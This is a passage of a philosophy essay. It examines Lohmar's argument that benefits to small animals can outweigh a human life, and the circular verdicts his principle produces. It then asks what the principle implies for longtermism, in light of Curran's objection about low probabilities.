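Lohmar then argues directly that small animals' benefits can count against a human life. His first reason is fairness. We treat members of a species unfairly if we never help them, even when we could give them individually significant benefits, however large the total. Donors can nearly always use money to save human lives, so absolute priority for humans would mean never spending any on these animals. It might even mean never taking a minute to let a bee out of the room, because those minutes add up to time that could help a human. He compares this to saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled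 people whose lives contain less well-being, which would obviously be unfair.

Someone who thinks that fairness applies only among humans will reject the comparison. Lohmar has no full answer to this, and he concedes that discrimination against animals may seem less grave. Setting aside even a modest budget to be fair to animals lets them outweigh some human lives, because the money could have saved those lives instead. This is true even if we treat human lives as more important in every direct conflict.

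The other reason is empathy. An animal's greatest joy may be faint or brief by our standards, but it is still a high point of that animal's life, and its life is all it has. Someone might object that a shrimp has no view about its life. Lohmar replies that we can ask what perspective would be appropriate for a creature with that capacity for welfare, even if it can't take that perspective itself. This also explains why mild headaches are different, since they are a small matter from the sufferer's point of view. Lohmar doesn't claim that the animal's good is as important as ours, and his argument doesn't imply it. He admits that neither argument is conclusive.

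Both arguments suggest measuring a benefit relative to what the beneficiary could ever have. Lohmar tentatively favoured comparing these relative sizes in the prize essay, but in the article he finds a problem with using them alone. Suppose that curing a human's headache is as large a benefit, in absolute terms, as saving a bee's life. The cure is trivial relative to a human's welfare range, while the bee gains nearly everything it could have. If only relative size counted, we would have to save one bee rather than spare the whole human population a headache. So he proposes that a benefit is relevant if either its absolute size or its relative size is large enough compared with that of the competing benefit.

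| Many of these | Against one of these | Absolute size large enough? | Relative size large enough? | Can they outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cured headaches | Human life | No | No | No |
| Cured headaches | Bee's life | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human lives | High-welfare life | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low-welfare animals' lives | Human life | No | Yes | Yes |

Lohmar leaves open whether relative size should depend on the individual's welfare range or on how well off they are. He accepts that headaches could count against a life if the sufferers had an extremely limited capacity for welfare. He also grants that his principle is less simple than either of its two parts.

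A more serious difficulty is that the principle's verdicts form a circle. Enough bees outweigh a human life, and enough cured headaches outweigh those bees, but no number of cured headaches outweighs the human life. So whichever option we choose, we ought to have chosen another. Partial aggregation already has this problem, because a series like Mogensen's can usually lead from deaths to headaches. Lohmar's version needs only three options, and two of them involve benefits of the same absolute size. Lohmar does not discuss the circle. He could say, with Mogensen, that "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive, but he would still need to tell us what to do when all three options are available.

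### Small capacities and small chances

Lohmar does not apply his principle to longtermism, so we can only infer its consequences there. Large-scale farm reform raises the non-identity problem, because it would change which animals are born. Lohmar says in the article that we shouldn't overstate the moral importance of this, since climate policy also changes which humans are born. His remark carries over fairly directly to longtermism, because someone who agrees with it will not give the non-identity problem much weight as an objection.

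The principle itself is much less help to longtermists. A bee can gain little because its capacity for welfare is small, but people in the far future will presumably have about the same capacity as we do. Their claims on us are weak because we have little chance of helping any one of them. A one-in-a-billion chance of a good human life is worth, in expectation, a billionth of that life, which is as tiny relative to a human welfare range as it is in absolute terms. Such a chance fails both of Lohmar's tests against the near-certain rescue of a patient. It would pass if we applied the tests to the lives at stake and ignored the probabilities, but then Curran's islander could veto the flight path.

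The supporting arguments don't transfer easily either. Lohmar's fairness argument is about beings we could benefit "in individually significant ways", and one chance in a billion is not a significant benefit to anybody. The fact that a future person's life is all they will have doesn't make us more likely to save it. A longtermist might measure a benefit against the most that *we* can do for someone, so that one chance in a billion would count as large if we could offer nothing better. But then curing a stranger's mild headache would count against saving a human life whenever it was the only thing we could do for the stranger.

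Curran's test of what one may refuse to sacrifice also separates the two kinds of case. A bee that could reason would presumably be allowed to refuse to give up its life for a human, while Harry may not refuse to cross the road. One could therefore accept everything Lohmar writes about animals and still agree with Curran about the far future.

Given Lohmar's article, critics of longtermism cannot dismiss a claim merely because it is much smaller than a competing one. They have to explain why a low probability, in particular, should make a claim irrelevant. Curran tries to do this with her case of Harry. To answer her, longtermists need an argument about risk, such as Francis's.
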